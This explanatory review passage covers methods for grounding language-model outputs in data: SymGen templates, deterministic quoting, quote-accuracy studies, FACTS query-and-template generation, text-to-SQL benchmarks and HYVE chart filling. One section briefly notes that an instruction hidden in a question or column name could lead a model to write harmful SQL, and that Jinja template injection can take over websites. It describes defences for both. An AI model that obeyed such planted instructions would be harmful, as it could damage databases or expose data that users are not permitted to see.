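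These results don't show a clear gain in factual accuracy over free-form generation when the data is already in the prompt. The obituary scores rose slightly in one setting and fell slightly in the other, while the financial answers stayed about the same with GPT-4 and got much worse with GPT-3.5. A strong model rarely miscopies a few short numbers, so filling templates prevented few errors and introduced some broken templates and bad comparisons. Neither experiment counted fabricated numbers separately, so SymGen may have reduced them without much effect on the totals. Filling might also help more with long tables, where models make more copying errors.

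Torroba Hennigen and colleagues point out that SymGen doesn't rule out hallucination. The words around an accurate reference may still be wrong, which leads to "verifiable but incorrect generations".

### Arithmetic with variables

SymGen did improve accuracy on difficult sums. This experiment used maths word problems, which come without a data store. The model copied the numbers from the question into variables and left the calculation to the parser. For a question about Olivia, who has 23 dollars and buys five bagels at three dollars each, the template looks roughly like this:

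`She has {% set left = 23 - 5 * 3 %}{{ left }} dollars left.`

The `set` command does the sum without printing anything, and the placeholder after it prints 8.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested SymGen on 200 school math problems from GSM8K and 200 from GSM-hard, which replaces one number in each GSM8K problem with a random number of up to seven digits. They compared it with *chain of thought*, where the model works through the steps in words, and *PAL*, where the model writes a Python program that a computer runs.

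| Correct answers | Chain of thought | SymGen | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-4 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 79.0% | 82.0% |
| GSM-hard, GPT-4 | 64.0% | 75.0% | 79.5% |
| GSM-hard, GPT-3.5 | 53.5% | 60.5% | 73.0% |

SymGen made almost no difference with small numbers, but with large ones it scored 11 points higher than chain of thought for GPT-4 and 7 points higher for GPT-3.5, because code did the arithmetic. PAL did better still, because Python is a much richer language than Jinja. In one failure, GPT-3.5 set the initial number of marbles to x, but Jinja can't solve for an unknown.

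### Checking the text by hand

SymGen was mainly meant to make text easier to check. Each inserted value keeps a link to its field, so the page can highlight the value and show its source when the reader hovers over it. In the study's practice round, a summary credited Stephen Curry with 38 points when he had scored 37. Hovering over the 38 showed that it was his team's three-point shooting percentage.

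Torroba Hennigen and colleagues recruited 60 people through Prolific, a website for research participants. They checked by hand that five game summaries by GPT-4 were correct, then made three faulty versions of each. In each faulty version, they swapped one reference for another whose value differed by at most two, so the mistake wasn't obvious. Each participant judged whether four summaries matched the table of statistics, two with highlighting and two without. On average, half the summaries were faulty, and participants earned extra for correct decisions.

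With highlighting, people took 1.98 minutes per summary instead of 2.50, about 20% less. They also rated the task 14% easier and felt about 5% more confident. In the exit survey, 83.33% agreed that the links made checking easier. But they caught no more errors with highlighting than without it.

This helps anyone who has to check a lot of reports, but the planted errors were ideal for SymGen because each was a wrong reference that readers could expose by hovering over it. None was in the plain wording, where there is nothing to hover over, so the study doesn't show how well people would catch a false comparison between two correct figures. Readers' added confidence is also slightly worrying, since they were no better at detecting errors.

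In the October 2024 MIT EECS article *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses*, Shannon Shen, who led the work with Lucas Torroba Hennigen, explains that the highlighting lets readers concentrate on the parts they need to worry about more. The article describes these as the phrases without highlighting. This is sensible as long as readers don't skip the highlighted parts altogether. The article warns that the model could cite the wrong variable without the person noticing.

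### Deterministic quoting

SymGen worked only with structured data such as tables. A hospital guideline or a company's safety manual is mostly prose, and the value a reader needs may be an entire paragraph. In April 2024 Matthew Yeung and two colleagues at Invetech, a company that designs medical devices, described a method they called *deterministic quoting*, which treats passages like database values.

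Invetech's system starts from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Normally the model then quotes or paraphrases those passages itself, but Invetech changed this process.

1. A program divides the documents into short passages, usually paragraphs, and gives each a unique title.
2. For each question, the system retrieves some passages and puts them in the prompt with their titles.
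3. The model writes an answer in its own words and adds quotes, each marked with the title of its passage.
4. Code throws away the text of each quote and keeps only the title.
5. It looks up the title in the index and inserts the stored passage. If the title doesn't exist, the model has made it up, and the system treats the quote as invalid.
6. The page shows the stored passages in blue boxes, separate from the model's own prose.

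In this basic version, the model writes out each quote in full, and the code then deletes it. This wastes tokens, but it lets developers adapt an existing system with few changes. Only the title has to be exact, and code can check it.

Most of the work is in preparing the documents. The titles have to distinguish sections that share a name, such as "Section 1: Introduction", whether they come from different manuals or from two revisions of the same manual. The divisions also have to make sense to a reader, because the system displays whole passages. A page is too long to read in a box, and a passage that starts halfway through a list of exceptions could mislead the reader.

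Invetech compared this system with an ordinary one, both using GPT-4, on 60 cases from a private dataset. No quote in a blue box contained made-up text, which follows from the design. The share of cases with made-up statements outside the boxes fell from 12% to 2%. The system gave relevant quotes in 92% of cases and answered the question in 88%, compared with 90% and 83% for the ordinary system.

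The fall from 12% to 2%, or from about seven answers in 60 to one, may not be due to deterministic quoting, which doesn't change the prose outside the boxes. The new prompt also told the model to rely only on the supplied passages and not to repeat their content, which leaves less prose to get wrong. Because the two systems differed in both quoting and prompt, the test can't show which change helped. Invetech calls the results preliminary and says the model can still pick an irrelevant passage or write something false next to a genuine one.

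### How well models copied quotes in 2026

Looking up the text is only worthwhile if models miscopy it, and by 2026 the best models almost never did, at least for short quotes. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 222 made-up clinical questions, together with sections from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. They asked each model to follow every claim with an exact quote from a guideline. Code then searched for each quote in the section the model cited, ignoring small formatting differences and allowing an ellipsis.

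| Model | Quotes found in the cited section | Claims with such a quote | Claims that the quotes fully support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 78.8% | 55.2% | 21.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.0% | 56.5% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66.2% | 36.3% | 13.2% |

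All 1,065 quotes that Claude Opus 5 wrote passed the check. For a model like that, looking up short quotes adds little accuracy, though the search is still useful as proof that a quote is genuine. Lookup adds more accuracy for small models, which companies often choose because they are cheaper. About a third of the quotes from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini failed the check.

The last column shows that an exactly copied quote may not support every part of a claim. Another model judged this support, and its verdicts agreed well with those of two human annotators on a sample of 70. Claude Opus 5 gave exact quotes for nearly all its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. In one answer, it recommended low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quote supported the aspirin, the dose and the purpose but didn't mention 12 weeks.

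Such claims weren't necessarily false. When a model searched the guideline sections for the missing evidence, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%, so most of the gap was due to quotes that were too short. Deterministic quoting might do better because it shows whole passages, but it also gives the reader more to read. Zhang and colleagues also found that a prompt asking for quotes to cover every point helped most models somewhat.

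Fine-tuning can make a small model copy more accurately. Chen and Ou (2026), in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, trained the small open model Breeze-7B on 582 examples to turn interviews with parents into teaching plans for children with special needs. The plans include a field for a parent's own words. In a small test on ten synthetic interviews, training raised the share of these quotes that matched the interview word for word from 25% to 81%, and even the best configuration reached only 88%.

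Code can also repair or prevent misquotes without using identifiers for passages. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues tried both on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B, in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026). They had noticed that the models' quotes often differed from the source by only a few words.

- For repair, a program compares the model's quote with passages in the cited document and substitutes the most similar one. It requires a similarity of at least 0.7, which is the number of words that the two texts share divided by the number of different words in both together.
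- For prevention, constrained decoding permits only tokens that continue some passage of the document. The quote is exact because the model can't write anything else.

On a set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-8B's quotes scored 12.80 out of 100 for overlap with the correct evidence when the model copied them unaided. Constrained decoding raised this to 55.11 and repair to 61.87, but on biomedical questions, Gemma's score fell from 28.84 to about 21 with either method. Both methods allow retries when a quote is invalid. On the general-knowledge set, all the retries failed about 40% of the time, and the user was told that the system couldn't answer.

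If the model misreads a dose of 5 mg as 50 mg and writes 50 in both the claim and the quote, the program repairs only the quote. The claim stays wrong, but an attentive reader can now see that it contradicts the quote.

The wrong-reference error seen with tables also occurs with prose. Both models were better at finding the right document than the right passage within it. With constrained decoding on expert-written questions, Qwen3-8B scored 65.80 for documents and 27.23 for passages.

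### Selecting lines by number

The simplest identifier for a piece of text is its line number. In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) numbered the lines of hospital guidelines and had models reply to doctors' questions with line numbers alone. Code then assembled the answer from those lines. Unlike deterministic quoting, this method keeps the model's prose out of the answer, so the model can't surround the quoted lines with false statements. The model also can't add an explanation or combine two rules into one.

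They compared this with asking the model to copy the relevant lines itself, on 96 questions about acute care. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the lines selected by number contained 94% of the words in the reference answers, and the copied lines contained 83%. But only 54% of the words in the lines selected by number were also in the reference answers, compared with 79% for copying. The combined score was 0.77 for copying and 0.63 for line numbers. The abstract's statement that line numbers outperformed direct copying is therefore true only of the share of reference words included.

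Even the difference in coverage may have little to do with line numbers, because the line-number prompt asked for as many relevant lines as possible, while the copying prompt asked for as few as possible. None of the measures counted altered words in the copied answers, so the comparison doesn't show how many copying errors the line numbers prevented.

Three clinicians from the research team rated the line-number answers. They considered 95.8% relevant and found no major omissions, though 6.2% contained a lot of unnecessary material. The extra material is acceptable in acute care, where a missing warning does more harm than an extra sentence. Selecting lines by number works less well with long documents. On national guidelines averaging about 5,200 words, GPT-5 mini selected an average of 441 words per answer, while the reference answers averaged 28.

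## Models write the database query together with the template, 2023 to 2025

A placeholder that names a field can fetch only values already in the data store. SymGen also allowed sums inside placeholders, but the model needed all the data in its prompt and had to name every field in the sum. This works for adding up two quarters of a basketball game, but not for averaging two million transactions.

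A database query describes a value, such as the total revenue for the North, rather than listing fields. The database then computes the value from however many rows match. A model needs the schema to write the query, but not the data. However, the model can now make errors in the query.

### Templates from a few sample records

In 2023 people still wrote most of these queries. In *Rethinking E-Commerce Search*, an opinion paper from the grocery delivery company Instacart, Wang and Na (2023) proposed turning a product catalogue into sentences and training a language model on them. Because writing templates by hand for every column would take a long time and give little variety, they asked ChatGPT to describe one product, a reduced-fat milk, in five ways. One description began "For just $3.00, you can enjoy the world's best milk". They proposed doing this for a few records, turning the descriptions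 into templates, and having code fill those for the rest of the catalogue.

As with TempLM, the fixed words can be wrong for some values. If the price becomes a placeholder but "just" stays, the output for a $90 bottle of wine will also read "just $90."

Wang and Na also suggested templates for query results. For example, a query that joins the product table to a nutrition table could supply the calories in a glass of milk. ChatGPT performed poorly when they gave it SQL as input, so they proposed giving it the query results instead.

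### Satyrn: fixed queries and free-form text

*Analysis Augmented Report Generation* (Sterbentz, Barrie and colleagues, 2024) describes Satyrn, a more cautious system in which developers set the analyses in advance and the model only writes the report.

For each dataset, a person fills in a description of what it contains (such as states and wildfires), the units of each column and the links between tables. They also mark which columns it makes sense to average, such as a fire's size but not its ID number. Developers then write a list of analyses for each type of report. A ranking report needs the target's value and rank, the top three, the average and a few other figures.

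To get a report, the user picks a type, a target and a measure, such as a ranking of Oregon by median fire size. Code turns each analysis into SQL, runs it, and puts the result into a sentence template, producing sentences such as "Oregon is ranked 4 according to median fire size." The model receives about a dozen such sentences and an instruction to write a natural-sounding report from them.

Satyrn fills templates for the prompt rather than the answer. The model doesn't write queries, so it can't make query errors, but it does write every number in the report. The last step is therefore still free-form generation, though the model works from a short list of computed facts.

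Sterbentz and colleagues generated 200 reports in eight subject areas and checked 3,319 claims by hand. GPT-4 without any data got 47% of its claims right. Code Interpreter, an OpenAI tool that let GPT-4 write and run its own analysis, got 58%. Satyrn scored about 30 percentage points higher than Code Interpreter, even with the small model Mistral-7B.

The wording of the facts mattered a lot for small models. When the prompt contained raw query results with headings such as `alias_0//County//name`, Mistral-7B did about as well as the two baselines. When the prompt gave the facts in plain sentences instead, its accuracy rose by 36 points and closed the gap to GPT-4.

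The baselines were fairly weak, though. The files for three of the eight subjects were too large for Code Interpreter, and many of its reports took several attempts. Another baseline, GPT-4 without data, had no access to the figures. In a report on poverty in Lake County, Illinois, it wrote X%, Y% and Z% in place of the rates and noted that these were placeholders.

The researchers also checked claims against Satyrn's own facts. They went back to the data when a baseline disagreed with a fact, but if Satyrn computed or worded a fact badly and the model repeated it, the claim would count as correct. The Lake County prompt contains a badly worded fact. Code compared the county's 24.71% fall in poverty with the 16.69% fall in the average for all counties, but the sentence template described the change as greater than "for all other Countys", which sounds as if Lake County had improved more than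 any other. GPT-4 correctly wrote that the fall was larger than average.

### How FACTS writes a query and a template

Satyrn offers three types of report, and a developer has to add any others. In *FACTS*, which researchers at McGill University and the Canadian bank RBC published in October 2025 and revised in April 2026, the model does this work. For each question, the model writes one or more SQL queries and a Jinja template for their results. Code can then rerun the queries and template on new data without calling a model.

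GPT-4o-mini does the writing, and a panel of three models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3) votes on each piece of work. Each answers yes or no with a short reason, and the majority decides. If the majority votes no, GPT-4o-mini revises its work using the reasons, up to three times.

1. **Questions and filters.** GPT-4o-mini reads the user's question and the schema, then writes up to ten guiding questions or filtering rules. For a summary of gross income, one rule might be to exclude expense transactions. The panel votes on each.
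2. **Query.** GPT-4o-mini writes SQL based on the accepted questions and rules. DuckDB, a database program that runs on the local computer, executes it. If the query fails or returns no rows, the panel receives the error or the empty result and suggests a correction.
3. **Template.** GPT-4o-mini writes a template that refers to the columns in the query's output. Its prompt includes three example summaries to set the style. The panel checks that the query returns every column the template uses and that the template can handle the number of rows. If they don't match, GPT-4o-mini revises both.

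The whole process, including the votes, used an average of 9,922 input tokens and 1,045 output tokens per question. The query went through an average of 1.36 rounds of refinement, and the template went through 1.84.

The guiding questions are of limited use because nobody answers them. In one example, a user asks for all documents that use templates of type BK. The panel accepted two guiding questions, both about whether to include BK templates that are no longer in effect. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a query that did not filter by date. This agreed with the reference answer, but the user never learned that the expired templates could have been left out.

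### The savings-account example

Another example answers a question about the three accounts with the highest savings balances. Slightly simplified, the query is:

```sql
SELECT accounts.name, savings.balance
FROM accounts JOIN savings
  ON accounts.custid = savings.custid
ORDER BY savings.balance DESC, accounts.name
LIMIT 3
```

The names and balances are in different tables, so the query matches them by customer number. It sorts the accounts from the highest balance to the lowest, puts equal balances in alphabetical order, and keeps the first three rows. The template, also simplified, then turns these rows into text:

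```
{% if values %}
The three highest savings balances are:
{% for row in values %}
- {{ row["name"] }}: {{ row["balance"] }}
{% endfor %}
{% else %}
No savings accounts were found.
{% endif %}
```

The filling step puts the query's rows into `values`, and the loop prints a line for each. If there are no rows, the template prints the text after `else`, so the reader gets a plain statement instead of a heading with nothing under it.

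The word "three" is fixed in the template, however, so at a branch with only two savings accounts, the summary will introduce two balances as three. If four customers share the highest balance, the query will drop the last one alphabetically, and the summary won't mention the tie. Inserting the row count into the template and keeping ties in the query would fix these problems.

Templates can also calculate, and their calculations can be wrong. The BK template removes duplicate names from the query's results, counts the remaining names, and prints "There are 5 documents". It would count two different documents with the same name as one.

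### Scores on three benchmarks

The researchers tested *FACTS* on three sets of questions about tables. FeTaQA has 2,003 questions with short answers, and QTSumm has 1,078 with paragraph-length answers. Each question in these two sets is based on a single Wikipedia table. QFMTS has 608 questions that need 1.8 tables on average. The table below gives BLEU and then ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the summary and reference share in the same order.

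| Method | FeTaQA | QTSumm | QFMTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form summary with the table in the prompt (DirectSumm) | 29.8 / 51.7 | 20.7 / 40.2 | 33.6 / 57.0 |
| Model plans the steps as a graph and a program runs them (SPaGe) | 33.8 / 55.7 | 20.9 / 41.3 | 45.7 / 68.3 |
| Query and template from a single prompt | 29.4 / 52.1 | 14.2 / 37.9 | 35.4 / 63.2 |
| *FACTS* with GPT-4o-mini in all three panel seats | 30.8 / 55.7 | 20.1 / 43.1 | 45.4 / 70.5 |
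| *FACTS* with the mixed panel | 32.6 / 58.9 | 21.9 / 45.8 | 46.0 / 70.8 |

The full system did better than free-form generation on all three sets, and the gap was largest where the answer needed several tables. SPaGe scored close to the full system. The version with only GPT-4o-mini is the fairer comparison, since the other methods also used GPT-4o-mini without Claude or DeepSeek. This version beat or matched SPaGe on ROUGE-L and scored slightly lower on BLEU.

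In the single-prompt version, reported in an appendix, GPT-4o-mini received the question, the schema and the same three examples, and wrote the query and template in one step. The full system's queries all ran without an error, compared with 83.2% of these. The single-prompt version also scored much lower on QTSumm, below even free-form generation. This test removes the guiding questions, the trial runs and the votes at once, so it doesn't show which of them helped. Trial runs alone could probably explain most of the rise to 100%, since the system keeps revising a query that fails.

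A query can run and still return the wrong result. *ESQ-Bench* (2026) includes a small pilot with GPT-4o-mini in which 45 of 46 queries ran but only 28 returned the correct result.

BLEU and ROUGE-L don't measure fabrication either. The BK summary had every fact right but scored only 83.2 on BLEU, because it left out an "and" and had "documents" where the reference had "document names". A wrong digit in a long summary may lower the score less than these wording differences did.

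### The human audit

People also checked 200 of the system's summaries, half from QTSumm and half from QFMTS. In 97% of cases the query matched what the user wanted, in 94% its results agreed with the reference summary, and in 98% the template reproduced those results faithfully. The researchers multiply the last two figures to estimate how many summaries are factually correct:

$$0.94 \times 0.98 \approx 0.92$$

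This assumes that a template is as likely to be wrong after a correct query as after an incorrect one. The assumption makes little difference. If query and template errors never occurred together, 92% of the summaries would have neither, and if every template error followed a wrong query, 94% would. The sample size matters more, since with 200 summaries the true share of correct queries could easily be anywhere from 90% to 97%.

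The 92% measures only whether the figures and facts are right, so a summary can pass both checks and still leave out something important. The 97% isn't a factor in the product, presumably because a query that misses the user's intention usually also gives a wrong result, which already counts against the 94%.

About 12 of the 200 summaries had a wrong query result and about 4 had a rendering mistake. Query errors were about three times as common as template errors, even on small, tidy tables.

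The panel didn't catch these queries. *FACTS* reports an error rate of about 3% for the panel, which averages 0% for the guiding questions and 6% for the queries. The voting prompt may be partly responsible. It contains the schema, the guiding questions, the query and any error message, but not the user's original question. It also treats an empty result as a failure. If no customer qualifies, the panel will probably reject a correct query, and GPT-4o-mini may then loosen the filter until the query returns some rows.

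Nobody audited free-form summaries in the same way, so the audit doesn't show how many made-up values the method prevented. Human evaluators compared *FACTS* directly only with SPaGe, on QFMTS. They saw two summaries without knowing which system had produced each, and could choose neither. They preferred *FACTS* for completeness in 55% of cases, for correctness in 59% and for having less unsupported content in 60%. The last figure is a preference rate, not a 60% reduction in hallucinations. SPaGe also runs programs to get its answers, so this comparison has little to do with free-form generation.

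### How often models write the right query

QFMTS draws on Spider, an older set of databases with about five tables each and clear column names. Company databases are much harder.

*BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024) contains 812 tables from three private data warehouses, with about 100 per database. In one example, a user asks about rooms in the "Stata building". The table of rooms has only building numbers, so the model has to find a second table and work out that the Ray and Maria Stata Center is number 32. The full query is more than 100 lines long.

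In a later revision, Chen and colleagues tested newer models. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a method that explores the database before answering, got 11.4% of the queries right, and GPT-5.2 got 10.8%. When the prompt included the correct tables, columns, codes and steps, GPT-5.2 got 30.1% right. *NIFT-SQL* (November 2026) still gives 10.8% as the state of the art and describes finding the right tables as the main bottleneck.

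Most business reports don't need queries of 100 lines. On simpler *BEAVER* questions that mainly required knowledge of the company's codes, the same exploring method averaged 32.0% across seven models. These models are also about a year old. *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark* (Brown, 2026) is closer to everyday use. It tested models on 201 questions, which they answered using the data warehouse of ClickHouse, a database company. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 76.6% correctly. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 11 points lower but cost $1 for the whole test, compared with $52 for Claude Fable 5.1.

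The best current estimate is probably that models answer about three in four questions correctly on a real company database, though it comes from a single company. AIMultiple, a technology research firm, reports 86.4% for Claude Fable 5.2, but counts only questions for which the model had picked the right database.

Public leaderboards show higher scores. The top entry on XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* leaderboard for Snowflake databases has 90.31%. *SALUS* (2026) points out that such scores depend on reference answers that may be wrong. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) found errors in 62.8% of the 121 examples in this benchmark that have public reference queries. In one, the annotators had swapped latitude and longitude. XLANG Lab has since updated the reference queries, so the error rate may now be lower.

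Errors in the answer key can also make a system look worse than it is. When Jin and Zhu corrected 100 questions from BIRD, another popular benchmark, one system's score rose from 62% to 81% and its rank from seventh to first. One BIRD question asks which state special school has the most pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query ranks the schools by a column that also includes kindergarten. A template with this query could be filled with the wrong school's name, even though the name came from the database.

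Models that are given only the schema also have to guess how the database spells its values. If GPT-4o-mini writes a filter to exclude rows whose category is "expense", but the table stores that category as "EXP", the filter excludes nothing and the query adds expenses to income. The query runs without an error and returns a plausible total, so the trial run won't reveal the problem.

One remedy is to let people define the important calculations in advance, as in Satyrn. Many companies do this with a *semantic layer*, a set of agreed definitions for terms such as revenue or active customer. The model picks a definition, and code generates the SQL. In a test by dbt Labs (2026), which sells such a layer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90.0% when it wrote the SQL itself and 98.2% with the layer. GPT-5.3 Codex went from 84.1% to 100%. These gains apply to questions the definitions cover. For other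 questions, someone has to add a definition or let the model write the query.

### Reusing a template

A bank with ten yearly tables can use one query and template for all of them if the columns stay the same, and code produces each new summary without another model call. In a test with 100 tables, *FACTS* was much faster than two methods that process each table from scratch, though with a single table it was slightly slower than one of them. Its running time also stayed flat as tables grew from 100 to 1,000 rows, while the other methods slowed because they put the rows in the prompt.

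These tests measured speed, so they don't show whether the reused summaries were still correct. A query can give the right answer on one table for the wrong reason. Suppose a user asks how far the North is ahead of the South in revenue, and the model writes a query that subtracts the lowest revenue from the highest. The query returns 845,230, which is correct for the current figures. If the South overtakes the North next year, the same template will report a lead for the North that doesn't exist.

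A developer can look for such queries by testing them on several versions of the data. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) accepts a query only if it agrees with a reference query on every database in a set, with 24 to 59 extra databases for each schema. A company won't have a trusted reference query for a new question, but a person would still find this mistake quickly by checking the results on a few invented tables, including one where the South is ahead.

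The researchers also tested whether a template still works when users phrase the question differently. GPT-5 reworded 100 questions and their reference summaries, and the system reused the original templates. The scores hardly changed, with a BLEU of 21.8. But a template always produces the same summary from the same table, so the test mostly shows that the reworded references still resembled the old text. In practice, the system would have to determine whether a new question means the same as an old one, because similar phrases such as "highest balances" and "highest average balances" need different queries.

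### When the schema changes

*FACTS* guarantees reuse only for an identical schema. If a column's name or type changes, the query or template may fail. The system doesn't detect the change or adapt to it, so someone has to generate a new template.

A renamed column usually causes an error in SQL, but Jinja by default prints nothing for a missing field. A mismatch between query and template could therefore produce a line with a customer's name and no balance. Developers can turn on a stricter mode that stops with an error. They can also store the column names and types with each template and compare them with the database before every run.

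This comparison won't catch a change in what a column means. If the bank starts recording balances in cents, the column keeps its name and possibly its type, but every balance in the summary becomes a hundred times too large. Ordinary new data can also break a template. The original savings query converts customer numbers from text to numbers before matching them, so it would fail on the first one that contains a letter.

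### Whether the data stays private

A bank or hospital may not be allowed to send customer records to an outside model. *FACTS* describes a method meant to expose only schemas and user questions, with queries and templates run locally. An appendix describes the models as outside services that can't see local data or query results.

The description of the voting process contradicts the privacy claim. In the last of the four votes, the panel judges whether the finished summary answers the question, and the prompt includes that summary. In the savings example, three outside models would therefore receive the names and balances of three customers. The pseudocode for the whole system leaves this vote out, so a company could avoid the problem by following the pseudocode.

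Query results could also leak through the trial runs. The text describes sending error messages and outputs to the panel when a query fails or returns nothing. An empty result reveals little, but database errors often include the value that caused them. If the savings query fails on customer number C104, the message may well contain "C104". Developers can prevent this by passing on only the type of error, or by using invented rows for the trial runs.

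The three example summaries in the template prompt are a smaller risk. In the experiments, the summaries and their tables came from public benchmarks, but a bank that used its own past reports as examples would send real figures to the model.

Even a system without these leaks reveals the schema and the question. *FACTS* acknowledges that column names about medical diagnoses may be confidential, and a question can name a patient. A company that can't accept this could run the models on its own computers.

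### Running code that a model wrote

The SQL and the template are both programs, and a model may write a harmful one by mistake or because of an instruction hidden in a question or a column name. The prompt in *FACTS* specifies a `SELECT` query, which normally reads data without changing it. But a prompt can't enforce this, and the paper doesn't describe a read-only connection or any other barrier. In the experiments, DuckDB ran on in-memory tables, so a stray delete command would have done little damage, but it could do serious damage to a company's live database.

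A read-only account with access to only the necessary tables solves most of this. The account should also respect the user's permissions, or an employee could get a summary of salaries they aren't allowed to see. In DuckDB, a `SELECT` query can also read other files on the computer unless a setting turns this off. A time limit stops queries that accidentally combine every row of one large table with every row of another.

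Expressions in Jinja templates can reach into the Python program that runs them, and attackers have long used this to take over websites. Jinja's sandboxed mode blocks the usual attacks. Most reports need only placeholders, conditions and loops, so developers could also reject any template that contains anything else.

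## Restoring the hidden part of long structured answers, April 2026

In *FACTS*, the model writes queries for existing tables. But many requests include their own data. An engineer investigating a slow network might paste thousands of measurements into the prompt as JSON and ask for a line chart. The chart specification has to repeat most of those measurements, and models tend to cut such lists short.

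HYVE, short for "hybrid view", avoids this by loading the data from the prompt into a temporary database. Tan and colleagues at the network equipment company Cisco published it in April 2026. The model receives a small part of the data and writes a chart with only a few points. Code then queries the database and fills in the rest.

### Loading the prompt into a database

HYVE first searches the prompt for blocks of JSON, or similar data in Python's notation, and separates them from the surrounding instructions. Before shortening anything, it copies each block into DuckDB, the database program that *FACTS* also uses. The database exists only in memory and lasts for one request.

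Machine data usually consists of long lists of records with the same fields. HYVE gives every value a path, such as `data.0.x` for the first record's `x` and `data.1.x` for the second's. After checking that all the records have the same fields and types, it merges the paths that differ only in their number into one column, `data.*.x`. Without this check, a list that mixes chart points with error messages would produce columns whose rows don't match up. If a record contains a long list, HYVE puts that list in a second table that links back to the record.

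The model then gets a shortened version of the data in two layouts:

- The *column view* puts all the values of a field together. It keeps the beginning and end of each long list, plus a few entries from the middle that seem relevant to the request. Tan and colleagues use it for charts and trends.
- The *row view* shows a few complete records, which is better for looking things up. To choose them, HYVE uses BM25, a standard search formula that favours records sharing rare words with the request.

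Where HYVE has left out rows, the prompt includes the number omitted. It also includes a description of the database tables and some example queries, which code generates from the actual tables.

Any mistake at this stage will carry over into the answer, because the filling step treats the temporary copy as correct. The risk is greatest with damaged JSON, which HYVE tries to repair, for example by adding missing closing brackets. If a log breaks off partway through a latency of 293 milliseconds, it could end with `"latency": 29`. Adding the brackets makes this valid JSON, and the database will contain a latency of 29. HYVE rejects repairs that lose too much of the original text, but it measures the loss in words made of letters, so it could miss a lost number.

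### Three ways to answer

After reading the shortened data, the model takes one of three routes.

1. **Direct answer.** If the visible part is enough, as when the user asks about a single record, the model writes the answer itself.
2. **Template.** For a chart or another long structured answer, the model asks to use a template. HYVE sends it detailed instructions, and in a second call the model writes the template, a query, and a list of where the results belong. Code does the rest.
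3. **Query, then answer.** For a count, an average or a comparison across tables, the model writes a query. Code runs it and adds the results to the conversation, and the model writes the answer in a second call.

Only the second route fills a template. In the other two, the model writes every value in the answer and could miscopy one, although it works from a short sample or query result. The third route resembles Satyrn, except that the model writes the query.

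HYVE uses at most two model calls per request by default, which keeps the cost and waiting time predictable. Developers can allow a few more so the model can correct a failed query.

The model also has to choose the right route. If it gets six rows and a note that 762 more are missing, it should query the database for the average, but nothing stops it from averaging only those six rows. Tan and colleagues don't report how often the model chose the wrong route.

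### Filling a chart with 2,304 points

One example is a line chart with three series of network measurements, from Newark, from a machine in Portland called `pdx-linux-ea`, and from New York. Each series has 768 points, apparently five minutes apart, which covers 64 hours. The database stores all three series in one table of 2,304 rows. In each row, `x` is the time, `y` is the measurement, `series_idx` is 0 for Newark, 1 for Portland or 2 for New York, and `_row_id` records the original order.

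The model writes a chart that contains only points it has seen. With one point per series, and without the settings for axes and colours, it might look like this:

```
{"series": [
  {"name": "Newark, NJ",
   "data": [{"x": 1770163200000, "y": 2.1}]},
  {"name": "pdx-linux-ea",
   "data": [{"x": 1770163200000, "y": 17.7}]},
  {"name": "New York, NY",
   "data": [{"x": 1770163200000, "y": 28.1}]}
]}
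```

This template has no marked gaps. It is a complete chart with too few points, and the instructions for filling it are separate. They consist of a query and *mappings*, each of which links a column of the query's results to a path in the template. The query below is the one in the example, and the mappings are in the same style:

```
SELECT x, y, series_idx FROM data
ORDER BY series_idx, _row_id

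x  ->  series.(series_idx).data.(N).x
y  ->  series.(series_idx).data.(N).y
```

In the paths, `(series_idx)` stands for the series number, and `(N)` marks the list the code should rebuild. The filling step works as follows.

1. It runs the query, which returns all 2,304 rows.
2. It looks for a grouping column in the mappings and finds `series_idx`.
3. It takes the 768 rows with series number 0 and puts that number into the paths, so the second one becomes `series.0.data.(N).y`.
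4. It checks whether the template has such a path and tries to correct the path if not.
5. It clears Newark's list and rebuilds it with 768 points. Each is a copy of the visible point, so the field names and nesting stay as the model wrote them. The code then writes in the times and measurements, in the order of the query's results.
6. It does the same for series 1 and 2.

The finished chart contains 4,608 numbers from the database. The model wrote six of them in this version of the template. If the results have no groups, as in a chart with one line, the code skips the third step and fills a single list.

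Step 5 uses the order of the results rather than the original row numbers because a query may leave rows out. If the user wants only the last 24 hours, the query returns the last 288 of Newark's 768 points. These are rows 480 to 767, counting from zero, so a new list that kept these numbers would start with 480 empty positions. Using the order of the results requires the query to sort them correctly. Without `ORDER BY`, a database may return rows in any order, and a chart that connects the points in that order could zigzag between real measurements.

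A filter can also cause misplacement. Suppose the user wants only Portland and New York. In the new template, Portland is at position 0 and New York at position 1, but in the database they are still series 1 and 2. The pseudocode uses the database's number in the path, so Portland's measurements would go to `series.1`, which is New York's line. That path exists, so a check for missing paths wouldn't catch the error. New York's measurements would go to `series.2`, which doesn't exist, and the pseudocode doesn't specify where the correction would put them instead. The model can avoid the problem by renumbering the series in its query, but matching series by name would be safer.

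### When the code can't fill the template

The code can't always determine how to group the results. For example, a chart of latency and packet loss for three cities might need two grouping columns, one inside the other. When the code finds a grouping it doesn't support, it returns the template unchanged.

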